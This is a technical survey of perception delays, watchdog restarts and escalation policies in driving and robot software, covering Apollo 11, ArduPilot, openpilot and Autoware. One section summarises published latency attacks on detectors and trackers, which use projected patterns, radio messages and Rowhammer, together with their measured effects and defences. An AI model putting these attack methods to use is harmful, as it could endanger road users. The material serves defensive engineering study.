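Restarting a single program is faster than restarting the whole system, but other programs may depend on what it held in memory. *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) describes a model car whose camera program sets aside a shared block of memory for images. Any other program that crashes restarts alone, but if the camera program crashes, the whole system restarts because the new block has an address the other programs don't know.

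Similar problems can occur in hardware. A developer warns in *STM32H7 ES0445 2.3.1 watchdog reset scope on CubeOrangePlus / H7 targets* that on some flight-controller chips, resetting only one processor core can leave the connection to shared memory locked. Resetting the entire chip would then be safer, though it interrupts more.

A restart also can't fix a cause outside the program. In *SUNSET* (2026), a test system for robots that repair their own software, shutting down and redeploying a program cleared most internal faults but did not fix a degraded camera image.

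### A second copy on standby

A warm standby is a second detector that has already started, loaded its weights and run its test images. By the earlier estimate, switching to it saves 1.64 seconds and reduces the outage to 1.2 seconds, or 14 metres of travel at 12 m/s. If it also receives the tracker's latest tracks, most of the remaining delay is the time taken to detect the stall. The standby takes up memory even when idle, and if it processes every frame, it also competes with the main detector for the GPU and can delay it.

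Separate computers avoid this competition but cost more. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent*, the robot took about 40 seconds to reboot a computer after a severe fault, while a second computer continued running perception. On the racing car in *HALO*, a monitoring program takes over the crashed component's task of passing position data to the controller, which is simple enough to duplicate. Two copies of the same detector can fail together, though, because an image that crashes the first will probably crash the second as soon as the system switches over.

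A saved snapshot needs less memory in normal operation. *CRIUgpu* (2025) can save a program's complete state, including its GPU memory, and restore it later. But the restore still has to create a new GPU context, the driver's working environment for a program, which took 50–83% of the restore time in *PhoenixOS* (2024). The snapshot also has to be from before the fault, or the restored program may stall again.

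### A restart in flight

ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones and model aircraft, restores selected data instead of a full snapshot. Its developers added a hardware watchdog after a plane's flight controller failed and the main loop stopped. The motor and control surfaces stayed at their last settings and the plane flew away.

After a watchdog reset, the autopilot skips the usual sensor calibration, which requires the aircraft to be still. It restores the home position and a tilt estimate saved less than 0.3 seconds before the failure. The pilot regains control and can rearm the motor without the usual checks. In a test that deliberately froze the processor, the plane was flying normally again within 3 seconds.

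Three seconds may be short enough for a stable plane at a safe height, but the developers warned that an aircraft rolling or pitching quickly when the reset occurs could have a wrong tilt estimate for several seconds. ArduPilot's *Independent Watchdog and Crash Dump* says only that the reset "may or may not save the vehicle". For serious software faults, the autopilot also saves a crash record, and current versions block arming while that record exists unless the user overrides this.

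Restored data can be wrong for the new situation. The open-source autopilot PX4 remembered its place in a mission through a reboot, so a vehicle could begin a new run by heading for an old landing point, according to Sayshara in *fix(mavlink): reset mission sequence on platform restart*. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, has the opposite problem. It doesn't save its place in an automatic mission, so after a reset in the air it would start the mission again from the beginning. Recording when the data was saved and whether the vehicle was airborne would help the program choose whether to resume the mission or start it again.

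### Apollo 11

The computer that landed Apollo 11 on the Moon in July 1969 restarted five times during the descent. In *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*, Eyles (2004), one of its programmers, attributes the restarts to an electrical mismatch in a radar interface. The mismatch made two of the computer's counters change up to 6,400 times a second each. Every change took 11.7 microseconds, so together they could use 15% of the computer's time. The programmers assumed about 13%, which exceeded the landing software's margin of 10% or less.

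Every two seconds, the computer scheduled a large job that calculated position, steering and thrust. It had too little time to finish one copy of this job before the next began. Each unfinished copy kept its working memory, and when no memory was left for a new job, the computer raised an alarm and restarted its software.

The programmers had prepared for restarts by saving waypoints in the calculations. A job that adds 1 to a stored number can add it twice if a restart makes the job run again. To prevent this, they made the job calculate the new value separately, record a waypoint, and only then replace the old value. After a restart, the job resumed from the waypoint. A tracker needs similar protection, or a restart could make it advance a pedestrian's estimated position twice for one frame.

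The restart kept only the newest copy of the landing job, much as a one-place queue keeps only the newest frame. It also dropped jobs that had no restart protection, including a display that Buzz Aldrin had requested. During the braking phase, dropping that display freed enough time for the computer to keep up.

In the next phase, the software also had to let the crew choose a new landing site. The essential jobs alone now needed more time than the computer had, so restarts cleared the backlog but couldn't reduce the load. Three alarms came within 40 seconds. They stopped after Neil Armstrong switched to partly manual control, which needed less computation.

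A detector that stalls because the street is crowded builds up a backlog again if it restarts with the same image size and the same programs competing for the GPU. The restart should also switch to a smaller network or stop a less important program.

### Limits on repeated restarts

A fault that returns soon after every restart can trap a machine in a loop of restarts. The log in *BlueROV2 navigator stability* shows an underwater robot's flight controller starting up about every four seconds. The robot's owner reported a loss of control, but the cause remained unclear. If a car's detector crashed five seconds after each recovery and took 2.84 seconds to come back, it would be unavailable 36% of the time, even though every restart would look successful.

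To detect a restart loop, the computer needs a record of earlier restarts. unisat's *ADR-006* (2026), a design note for a small satellite, points out that the satellite's fault counter was in memory that every reboot erased, so it could restart repeatedly without any record of it. The new design puts the log in memory that the startup code doesn't clear. The drone software ROSflight keeps a reset count in its backup data, along with the last error code and a checksum to detect corruption.

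The system can use the count to change its response. It might restart the detector with its normal settings after the first failure and with a smaller network after the second. After a third failure within ten minutes, it might bring the car to a safe stop instead of restarting the detector again.

### Running but not working

A Tesla recall involving a communication fault, not a watchdog restart, shows how perception can keep running and still cause harm. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes a software update released on 23 October 2021 to 11,704 cars, a figure Tesla later corrected to 11,728. When a car woke from a standby mode in which one of its two computer chips was asleep, the update could break communication between the chips. The video neural networks on the affected chip then ran "less consistently than expected". They sometimes reported negative velocities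 for other vehicles, and the car could give false collision warnings or brake for no reason.

Tesla doesn't explain how irregular timing led to wrong velocities. Results may have arrived out of order. If a car ahead is 30, 31 and 32 metres away in three successive frames, and the software receives the third result before the second, the car appears to move backwards.

A basic heartbeat would probably have missed the fault, because the networks were still running. Even a count of results per second would be the same for ten evenly spaced results as for two bursts of five. Checks on the time between results and the order of their capture times are more likely to catch it. So is a plausibility check, since a car driving ahead at a steady speed can't reverse direction within a tenth of a second.

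Tesla received 39 customer reports that were or might have been related, and knew of no crashes or injuries. Within hours of the first reports, it cancelled pending installations and then, depending on the car, restored older software, switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, or did both. Switching off these features stopped the false braking but also removed their protection in real emergencies. Tesla released a corrected version on 25 October, and by 12 November all the affected cars had that version or a later one.

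## Inputs designed to slow perception down

Tesla's fault was an accident, but an attacker can delay perception on purpose. A latency attack is an input or a competing program that makes perception late, whether or not it also makes the results wrong. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these attacks from ordinary flooding, in which an attacker sends too many requests. A latency attack can be a single normal-sized image that makes the software do far more work than usual. If the detections stay correct, an accuracy check won't reveal the attack.

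### What an attacker needs

In most published attacks, the attacker alters pixels after the camera captures an image and before the detector receives it. In a car, that means controlling something like the camera's driver software. Someone with that access could also block the images, but missing images are easier to notice than slow processing.

A physical attack needs no access to the computer. The attacker puts a pattern where the camera can see it, for example with a projector. The pattern can't cover the sky, and it has to stay visible in daylight and keep working as the car moves. Some cars exchange sensor data by radio to detect objects hidden behind obstacles, and an attacker could send harmful data in those messages.

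An attacker who can run software on the perception computer can slow perception without altering the images, through the memory and GPU that the programs share.

Image-based attacks usually also require knowledge of the victim's detector. Muller, Song and colleagues found in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception* that patterns made for one size of YOLOv5 didn't slow down the other sizes.

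### Work that grows with the input

A detector's filter removes duplicate boxes by comparing them in pairs. If n boxes don't overlap, the filter removes none and makes up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. An attacker therefore tries to make the detector report many separate objects that don't exist. *Overload* (2023) notes that filtering takes negligible time on clean images and a powerful GPU, but matters on small devices.

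Networks with early exits are another target, because an image that keeps their confidence low stops them from exiting early and saving time. *A Panda?* (2020) introduced such an attack, called DeepSloth.

Trackers are vulnerable because they compare each new box with every object they are tracking, and keep objects for a while after they disappear. If a tracker receives at most 500 boxes per frame and keeps lost objects for 30 frames, false objects could in principle create about 15,000 tracks. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacks the tracking stage.

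The table shows five early attacks, all digital. The figure for Phantom Sponges comes from Muller and colleagues, and the others come from the survey by Gu and colleagues.

| Attack | Target | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSloth | Early exits, with later layers on a remote server | From 0.5 or 7.4 ms to about 11 ms, depending on the images |
| Phantom Sponges | Box filtering, with one pattern for many images | 45% longer detection time |
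| Overload | Box filtering on small devices | Up to 10 times the normal time per image |
| SlowLiDAR | Six LiDAR detection systems | Longer run times, with no comparable figure |
| SlowTrack | Tracking | 453.8 times for the tracker, 28.4 times for all of camera perception |

SlowTrack's two figures differ because tracking is normally a small part of the work. If a stage takes a fraction f of the normal time and an attack makes it A times slower, the whole chain becomes

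1 + f(A − 1)

times slower. SlowTrack's averages imply that tracking normally took about 6% of the time. In a driving simulator, about 95% of the attacked cars crashed, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks.

In *TrackShield*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) ran SlowTrack's attack on a Jetson AGX Orin. The average number of tracks rose from 20.5 to 1,678, and tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 ms. The whole pipeline normally took about 39 ms, so the tracker could have become almost 20 times slower before the pipeline missed a 100 ms deadline, but the attack made it 43 times slower. The attack also ruined the results by adding 189,508 false boxes over 400 frames.

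### Projectors, radio messages and shared memory

Muller and colleagues built DetStorm, which projects patterns onto walls, signs and vehicles. They carried out 34 attacks outdoors, 15 of them in daylight, and recorded the scenes with a self-driving car's camera. They then replayed the recordings on several processors.

| Processor | Normal latency | Average under attack | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
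| Jetson Nano | 0.13 s | 7.17 s | 8.10 s |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.11 s | 3.20 s | 6.05 s |
| RTX 2080 Ti, the car's GPU | 0.06 s | 1.79 s | 3.00 s |
| RTX 3080 | 0.01 s | 0.17 s | 0.56 s |

For a car travelling at 12 m/s with a pedestrian 40 m ahead, the stopping formula allows 1.58 seconds for the whole chain. The average delay on the car's own GPU exceeds this limit, but even the longest delay on the RTX 3080 stays within it. The projections and computing delays were real, but the car was stationary during the measurements. The collisions occurred in a simulation with Autoware, where delays of 0.27 seconds or more were enough to cause them.

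*SlowPerception* (2024) also used a projector. The survey reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds and a 97% collision rate in simulation. *CP-FREEZER* (2025) used radio to attack cars that combine each other's sensor data. According to the survey, the attack increased processing time more than 90-fold, to over 3 seconds per frame, and succeeded in every test on a real vehicle testbed.

An attacker can also change the network itself. *Bit Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (2025) used Rowhammer, in which repeated memory accesses flip bits in neighbouring memory cells. The survey reports that flipping 31 bits added as much as 71.6 ms of latency, a 20.4-fold increase.

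Attacks through memory contention go back to at least 2007, when Moscibroda and Mutlu described "denial of memory service" on multi-core processors. *Memory Under Siege* (2025) reports that competition for parts of a shared cache can disrupt work on other cores, and *ShadowScope* (2025) simulated a program that slows others on the same GPU through its memory traffic. None of this work measured a perception system under attack. However, unrelated programs accidentally stretched one of Sinha and colleagues' inferences from under 1 ms to 98 ms, and a program written to interfere could presumably do at least as much.

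### Whether box-filtering attacks work in practice

*Latency NMS Attacks* (2025) re-tested four published attacks on box filtering, including Phantom Sponges and Overload. It found that they didn't produce the claimed slowdowns or transfer to other models, and that the delays stayed within what the rest of the system could tolerate.

According to the survey, the researchers reached that conclusion by timing the filter with artificial boxes. On a GPU, no reachable number of boxes would make the filter exceed budgets of 100 to 500 ms. On a CPU, the result depended on how many candidates the detector could produce. YOLOv5's limit of 25,000 allowed delays of 2 seconds, while YOLOv8's limit of 8,000 kept them under 500 ms.

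DetStorm's delays of several seconds seem to contradict this. The difference is partly because the re-test examined only filtering, while tracking caused 42% of the total latency in Muller and colleagues' experiments. But filtering caused another 41%. If that share held on the Jetson Nano, filtering alone took about 3 seconds, perhaps because its GPU is so weak. The re-test left out DetStorm because its code wasn't public, so the disagreement remains open. The evidence for a serious threat is stronger for trackers and for small, old processors than for box filtering on a modern GPU.

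### The responses under attack

Aborting late frames helps against a brief attack, but if a projected pattern stays in view, every frame is late and the car soon has to brake.

A time limit on early exits still bounds the network's running time, but the answers get worse. DeepSloth also cut accuracy by 75–99% when the attacker knew the network. An early exit in the detector doesn't protect the tracker, because the early output may contain just as many false objects.

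Shrinking the image limits how many false boxes an attacker can create. YOLOv10 considers 8,400 positions in an image of 640 by 640 pixels, and would consider 4,725 at 0.75 scale. Resizing can also disrupt the attacker's pattern. In one test that the survey describes, it cut the time an attacked detector spent filtering boxes by 90%. But if an adaptive system lowers its resolution after every delay, an attacker can keep it at low resolution. In the earlier example, lower resolution shortened the detection range from 72 m to 54 m, so the system could miss pedestrians between those distances.

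With DetStorm's average delay of 1.79 seconds on the car's GPU, the data in use could be up to 3.6 seconds old by the earlier formula, even if the system keeps only the newest frame. At 12 m/s, the car would travel 43 metres in that time.

Dropping work inside the pipeline can also discard real objects. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) digitally attacked a traffic-monitoring system in which a detector passes vehicles to a number-plate reader. Throughput fell from 0.578 to 0.006 images a second. Short queues between the programs brought it back to 50–69% of normal, but only by dropping 96.1–96.7% of the detections waiting for further processing. The queues dropped nothing on clean images, but under attack they had no way to separate false vehicles from real ones. An operator who watched only the frame rate would have thought the system had largely recovered.

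A watchdog can make the attack worse. Suppose it restarts the detector after 500 ms without a result, and the attack makes each result take 1.79 seconds. The watchdog then restarts the detector before it finishes its first frame, and does so again each time the detector processes the same pattern. Without the watchdog, the car would at least get a late result every 1.79 seconds. Restarting a tracker clears the false tracks, but it also clears the real ones, and the false ones soon return.

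A limit on repeated restarts ends this loop with a safe stop. This is much better than a collision, but it lets the attacker stop cars wherever the pattern is visible. The survey warns that a safety fallback can become a target. A designer can reduce this risk by having the car stop away from moving traffic, but can't remove it without letting the car drive on with unreliable perception.

### Caps on boxes and tracks

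Many detectors limit the number of boxes that leave the filter, but by then the filter has usually made all its comparisons. The re-test lowered this limit from 300 to 10, which cut the number of boxes passed on under attack from 152–300 to 6–8. That reduces what a tracker receives in each frame but doesn't make the filter faster. To protect the filter, the system has to limit the candidates that enter it.

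A cap on each frame's boxes doesn't limit the tracks that build up over many frames, which is why SlowTrack works despite a limit of 500 boxes. TrackShield therefore adds caps inside the tracker. It sets each one near the 99th percentile of the number of boxes or tracks in normal video. On the main test video, this allowed at most 564 comparisons between boxes and tracks per frame. It can also limit new tracks and delete suspicious ones. These are the results on the AGX Orin:

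| Situation | Average tracking time | Frames over 50 ms in total |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, caps only | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full defence | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

The defence restored the timing but not the tracking. In a separate accuracy test, the attacked tracker missed 8,263 of 12,075 real boxes without the defence and 12,047 with it. The defence removed nearly all the false objects, but during a long attack it also deleted every new track, real or false, so a planner would receive on-time output showing a nearly empty road.

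In *TrackShield*, Gu and colleagues argue that a degraded result on time still gives other safety mechanisms a chance to respond, whereas a stalled pipeline leaves the car acting on old data. This holds only if those mechanisms receive a signal that the result is degraded. The caps could provide that signal, because in the accuracy test at least one of them cut off boxes or tracks on every attacked frame, compared with 11.2% of normal frames. A single capped frame is weak evidence of an attack, but a long run of them should make the car slow down and stop assuming that space with no detected objects is safe.

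Limiting the number of boxes passed to the tracker can hide people even when nobody is attacking. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested such a cap in *TrackFlood*. With the detector RT-DETR, a mild attack made the detector and tracker together 8% slower. A cap of 40 boxes kept 97% of the detections in normal traffic, but the attack still made the system 7% slower. A cap of 10 almost removed the slowdown but kept only 42% of the detections in normal traffic.

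The cap discards the boxes with the lowest confidence, which often belong to small, distant or partly hidden people. At a junction with 25 road users, a cap of 10 might keep the cars and drop a child behind a parked van. Muller and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this ranking by creating enough confident false boxes to push all the real ones past the limit. A cap in a car therefore needs to be well above the number of objects in the busiest normal scene, and the processor has to be fast enough to handle that many.

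A cap also does not protect the stages that run before it. When Gu and colleagues moved TrackShield's caps to a tracker that first runs a small network on every detected object, tracking under attack still took 10.94 seconds per frame. The network, which ran before the caps, took 10.85 of those seconds.

### Fixed-work networks, training and isolation

Some newer detectors avoid duplicate boxes without a filter, so they do the same work on every image. *TrackFlood* attacked three of them on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detectors' run times stayed within 1% of normal, but the extra boxes from the attack slowed the trackers that used the detectors' output.

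The damage depended on how much the attacker changed the image. Changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, which are hard for a person to see, made the combined time 9–47% longer with the tracker ByteTrack, and no frame missed a 33 ms deadline. Changes of up to 32 levels made it 13.5 times longer with another tracker, OC-SORT, behind one of the detectors, and every frame was late. Fixed-work detectors are still an improvement because they remove one target and leave the designer fewer stages to limit.

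Training can make a detector less likely to report false objects. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) did this, and the survey reports that the detector's speed under attack rose from 13 to 43 frames a second on a Jetson Orin NX. But training doesn't set a hard limit, and an attacker can look for new patterns that work on the retrained network. For networks with early exits, *A Panda?* found that standard training against altered images didn't stop DeepSloth.

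Cleaning the images has a similar weakness. In the re-test, JPEG compression removed most of the false boxes from one detector. But in a related experiment on a system that sends images it is uncertain about to a remote server, attackers who accounted for the cleaning defeated all twelve methods tested.

Isolation helps against competing programs, not harmful images. Reserving CPU cores or part of the GPU made timing much steadier in the experiments described earlier, but it didn't prevent every overrun, and none of the competing programs was designed to cause delays. Reserving part of the GPU also doesn't by itself reserve memory bandwidth. It is safer to run software that perception doesn't need, such as entertainment apps, on a separate computer with its own memory.

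## How driving and robot software combines these measures

A crowded street, a hung GPU job and an attacker's projection can all delay the detector's result, and the delay can look the same at first. The machine has to respond before the cause is clear, so it needs a policy that starts with a mild response and escalates if the delay continues.

### The order of escalation

A typical policy might have four levels:

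| Response | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network or image | The next frame probably won't finish in time | For several seconds, predictions show that the full version would fit |
| Stale output, marked as old | A deadline passes without a result | A fresh result arrives |
| Restart | No result arrives within the watchdog's timeout | The component delivers several results on time |
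| Safe stop | The data reaches its age limit, or restarts keep failing | Fresh tracks show a clear path, or a person approves |

The levels can overlap. A safe stop has to begin when the data reaches its age limit, even if a restart is under way, because the restart may not finish in time.

The software should require less evidence to escalate to a stronger measure than to return to a milder one. A needless switch to a small image reduces accuracy somewhat for a few seconds, but a premature return to the large one causes another late frame. A restarted component should begin with the settings that need less computation.

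Different programs can also need different responses. Overbot, a driverless vehicle built for the DARPA Grand Challenge desert races, uses a configuration file to set a watchdog limit and a response for each program. RELAUNCH restarts only the failed program, STOP brings the vehicle to a controlled stop and then restarts, and REBOOT triggers an emergency stop and reboots the system. The robot framework Beam Bots allows the robot a maximum number of restarts within a set number of seconds, after which it gives up. Its top safety layer is a physical emergency stop that cuts the power without relying on software.

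Engineers call the end state of a stop a minimal risk condition. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes a proposal to rank the possible end states, which include stopping in an active traffic lane, on a narrow or wide shoulder, or in a parking lot. A proposed international standard, described in BSI's *ISO/TC 204 N 4732, ISO/NP 23793-1 Intelligent transport systems*, begins with two simple manoeuvres, stopping straight ahead and stopping in the lane. A car that has lost perception may be limited to these two, because it must detect that the shoulder is free before pulling over.

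### openpilot hands over to the driver

openpilot steers, accelerates and brakes an ordinary car while a driver supervises. Its driving network runs 20 times a second, a rate that *openpilot 0.9.9* confirms for the June 2025 release, so each run has to fit into 50 ms.

When the network falls behind, openpilot drops frames and counts them. The network runs on a frame only if the previous frame also arrived. Qodo's *Testing Modeld Vision Processing Framework in openpilot* reproduces the developers' test of this rule. If frame 10 is missing, the network also skips frame 11 and next runs on frame 12, so the gap between results grows from 50 to 150 ms. If every second frame were missing, the network would never run.

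In openpilot's 2024 code, losing more than 20% of frames triggers an alert that tells the driver to take control immediately. If the problem doesn't clear within three seconds, openpilot disengages. At 30 m/s, the car travels 90 metres in those three seconds. A driver who needs the 2.5 seconds that road designers assume would take control half a second before openpilot disengages. Qodo's *Testing State Machine Transitions in openpilot Self-Driving System* also covers this countdown.

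A hung network can't send its count of dropped frames, so openpilot also checks the messages between its programs. It alerts the driver if a program crashes, sends nothing for ten times its normal interval (half a second for the driving network), or averages more than 10% over that normal interval between messages.

The message check should usually trigger before the frame count does. If 20% of frames go missing at random, the network produces results for 0.8² = 64% of all frames, which makes the average interval between results 56% too long. In 40,189 hours of engaged driving with version 0.8.12, from December 2021, the alert for a lagging network occurred once and the alert for communication problems occurred 260 times. Later versions use different networks and, in part, different hardware, so those rates may no longer hold.

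An alert can also point to the wrong cause. In *Ioniq 6 CAN Bus Disconnected Message*, a 2024 GitHub bug report, the driver received a warning that the car's internal network had been disconnected. A developer suspected that one of openpilot's own programs had stopped passing on messages for 200 ms, but a driver who believed the warning would look for a loose cable instead.

openpilot has no smaller network to switch to when the main one lags, and it doesn't bring the car to a stop in that case. Several of its alerts ask the driver to reboot the device. This follows from its design, since *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* requires the driver to pay attention at all times and to be able to retake control immediately. The same policy would be useless in a car without a driver.

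### Autoware and Apollo stop the car

Autoware's *mrm_handler* program chooses a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) when something fails, according to its November 2025 documentation. Ten times a second, it checks a summary of which driving modes and manoeuvres are available. If no summary arrives for more than 0.5 seconds, the car makes an emergency stop. The next check can come up to 0.1 seconds later, so a car at 12 m/s could travel about 7 metres before the handler reacts.

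That limit applies only to the summary. If the detector hangs while the summary keeps arriving, the car stops only if another check notices the missing detections and changes the summary. A designer therefore has to add the detector's timeout to the handler's reaction time.

Autoware's *Fail-safe*, from around version 1.9.0, lists three manoeuvres: a comfortable stop, a pull-over and an emergency stop with as much deceleration as possible. The first two can turn into an emergency stop, but an emergency stop can't revert to a gentler one, so a brief improvement in the data doesn't make the car release its brakes mid-stop. The standard launch configuration disables the pull-over. The handler's defaults also disable the comfortable stop, so a developer who runs it without the standard configuration gets only emergency stops.

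The handler can return to normal driving if the emergency ends within five seconds. Otherwise, it stays in the emergency state. These settings don't include a minimum fault-free time, so a two-second fault that recurred every ten seconds could make the car brake repeatedly. Another setting prevents any return to normal driving, but it is off by default.

An older version, described in Autoware's *emergency handler*, could request a driver takeover and then wait up to 10 seconds before starting the manoeuvre. A vehicle travelling at 12 m/s covers 120 metres in that time. According to the newer documentation, the interface for such requests isn't released yet.

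The handler doesn't shrink images, switch networks or restart a detector. Autoware does drop old frames, but it does so in the message queues, without the handler. Baidu's Apollo also separates these jobs. A monitor checks its programs and the messages between them, and a module called Guardian can replace the normal driving commands with braking. Apollo dropped frames in the *ADPerf* test because of how it reads messages, not because of the monitor.

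Control software from the Technical University of Munich has two emergency levels. According to TUM's *System module*, the car follows a prepared emergency path at the first level and brakes hard with its wheels straight at the second. Braking with straight wheels requires no perception or planning, but in the 100-metre bend from the earlier example, a car braking from 12 m/s at 7 m/s² would stop half a metre to the outside of its intended path.

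### How the responses interfere

Suppose a detector takes 80 ms with the full image and 35 ms with a small one, frames arrive every 100 ms, and each result is due 100 ms after capture. Another program then slows the GPU and doubles both times, to 160 and 70 ms. If one controller responds by shrinking the image and a second by halving the frame rate, the GPU is busy for only 70 of every 200 ms, although the smaller image alone would have been enough. Both controllers may then respond to the spare time by switching back together, which causes the overload again. To avoid this, one program should control both image size and frame rate.

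A single controller can also oscillate. Suppose it switches to the small image after two missed deadlines in a row and returns to the full image after five results on time. The small image takes 70 ms, so five results arrive on time and the controller returns to the full image. The next two frames are late, the detector drops a third while it catches up, and the controller switches back to the small image. While the load lasts, three of every eight frames have no result on time.

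If the controller waited for 50 results before switching back, this would fall to three in 53. It is better to predict the full image's processing time before switching. The small image is taking twice its normal time, so the full image would probably take twice its normal 80 ms, and the controller should keep using the small image.

Restarting a detector adds to the load because it has to read its weights and set up the GPU again. This can slow the other networks enough that their watchdogs restart them too. The software can restart one component at a time and give the others more time while it loads.

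The restarted program also needs a longer limit, and Overbot's configuration sets a separate one for the time between launch and the first watchdog signal. A start-up limit also catches a restart that never finishes. In GitHub's *Bug Report*, an owner describes an openpilot device running version 0.11.0, from March 2026, that stayed on its opening screen indefinitely after the car had been off for a while.

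Lowering the frame rate can trip a timeout in another component. OpenMV recommends setting a watchdog to two to three times the slowest observed loop. If that loop takes 120 ms at ten frames a second, a 250 ms timeout is within the recommended range. But if the policy later processes only every third frame, results come every 300 ms and the watchdog restarts a healthy detector. The timeout has to change with the frame rate or be long enough for the slowest rate from the start. Similarly, slowing openpilot's network from 20 to 18 runs a second would make the average interval between messages 11% too long and trigger an alert from its message check.

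One protection can cause the fault that another reports. openpilot uses a separate board called panda, which blocks commands to the car when panda and openpilot disagree about the car's state. If panda blocks them for too long, the car's own computers may report a fault, and openpilot then raises an alert that the steering or brakes are unavailable.

### One overload on a delivery robot

The figures in this example are illustrative. A delivery robot drives along a pavement at 2 m/s and uses the detector described above, with ten frames a second and a one-place queue. It brakes at 2 m/s², and its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. The designers want it to stop for anyone who steps out at least 3 metres ahead, so the stopping formula allows

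L_max = 3/2 − 2/(2 × 2) = 1.0 s

Subtracting the 0.2 seconds for the brakes leaves a data-age limit of 0.8 seconds.

Each time the detector misses a deadline, the robot extrapolates the last tracks to the current time and publishes them marked as stale. After two misses in a row, it switches to the small image. The watchdog restarts the detector if it has produced no result for 0.6 seconds, and the robot brakes when the data is 0.8 seconds old.

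At time zero, another program doubles the inference times. Five seconds later, a GPU job hangs. In rows where a new result arrives, the table lists the age of the data that result replaces.

| Time | Event | Data age | Distance since that frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 s | First late result arrives | 0.26 s | 0.52 m |
| 0.32 s | Second late result arrives, and the small image takes over | 0.32 s | 0.64 m |
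| 0.39 s | First small-image result arrives | 0.29 s | 0.58 m |
| 0.47–4.97 s | Small-image results arrive on time | Up to 0.17 s | 0.34 m |
| 5.10 s | The hung frame misses its deadline | 0.20 s | 0.40 m |
| 5.57 s | The watchdog restarts the detector | 0.67 s | 1.34 m |
| 5.70 s | The data reaches its age limit, and the robot commands braking | 0.80 s | 1.60 m |
| 5.90 s | The brakes take hold | 1.00 s | 2.00 m |
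| 6.90 s | The robot stands still | 2.00 s | 3.00 m |
| 8.17 s | First result after the restart arrives | 3.27 s | 3.00 m |

Switching to a smaller image fixes the slowdown within 0.4 seconds without the robot having to brake, but it can't fix the hang. During the hang, the planner keeps receiving stale output, and the data age keeps rising because the robot measures it from the original capture.

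If the robot had waited for the restart instead of braking, it would have travelled 6.5 metres while relying on a frame that showed only 3 metres clear. Even when it brakes, it uses all 3 metres, so a real robot would need a shorter age limit or a lower speed to leave a margin.

The robot waits for ten on-time results before it moves, which takes until 9.07 seconds. It still uses the small image because inference is taking twice its normal time. If the other program ends at 20 seconds, inference on the small image takes 35 ms again, and the controller predicts 80 ms for the full image. After ten more seconds without a slowdown, the controller switches back to the full image.

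### Testing the whole policy

The delivery robot's policy depends on several limits that work only in combination, so testing each component separately isn't enough. In fault injection, testers deliberately cause faults and observe how the whole machine responds.

| Injected fault | How to cause it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hold back results by 50 ms, 100 ms and so on | Whether each response starts at the intended point |
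| Hung process | Pause the program, then separately block only the thread that waits for the GPU | Whether the watchdog depends on real results |
| Heat | Run at full load in a hot enclosure | Whether time predictions follow the falling clock speed |
| Competing load | Run other programs that use the GPU and memory heavily | Whether responses oscillate or set off further restarts |

The heat test has to last long enough for throttling to begin, which took 14 to 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi described earlier. Testers should also inject a second fault while the system is responding to the first, for example by making the comfortable stop fail and checking that the emergency stop takes over.

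openpilot's frame-dropping test is a small example of fault injection. It sends the network blank images, withholds the road camera's image about 10% of the time, and checks that the network produces results only when it should. *openpilot Documentation* also describes ten devices that continuously replay recorded routes. Replay can expose timing problems on the real hardware, but the recorded car doesn't respond to a late command, so it can't show whether the delay would cause a crash. That requires a simulator or a test track.

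The choice of test route matters too. *troubleshooting lidar*, a set of undated engineering notes, describes a localization system that lost LiDAR frames. Its output looked correct when the vehicle drove slowly in a straight line but drifted from the true position in sharp turns and fast lane changes, so a test on a straight road would have missed the problem.

Miss rate alone can't show which policy is better. Suppose testers run the delivery robot's overload with three different data-age limits:

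| Age limit | Does it stop for the slowdown? | Distance travelled on the last frame before the hang |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | Yes | 2.0 m |
| 0.8 s | No | 3.0 m |
| None | No | 6.5 m |

The detector misses the same deadlines in all three cases. The shortest limit leaves a metre to spare after the hang, but it also stops the robot for a slowdown that switching to the smaller image would have fixed. Testers therefore have to count unnecessary stops as well as collisions, and record how hard the robot braked.

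Faults injected at random times would rarely coincide with a person stepping out, so testers also have to inject them just before someone appears. Even if a hundred such runs produced no collisions, the true collision rate in that situation could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.
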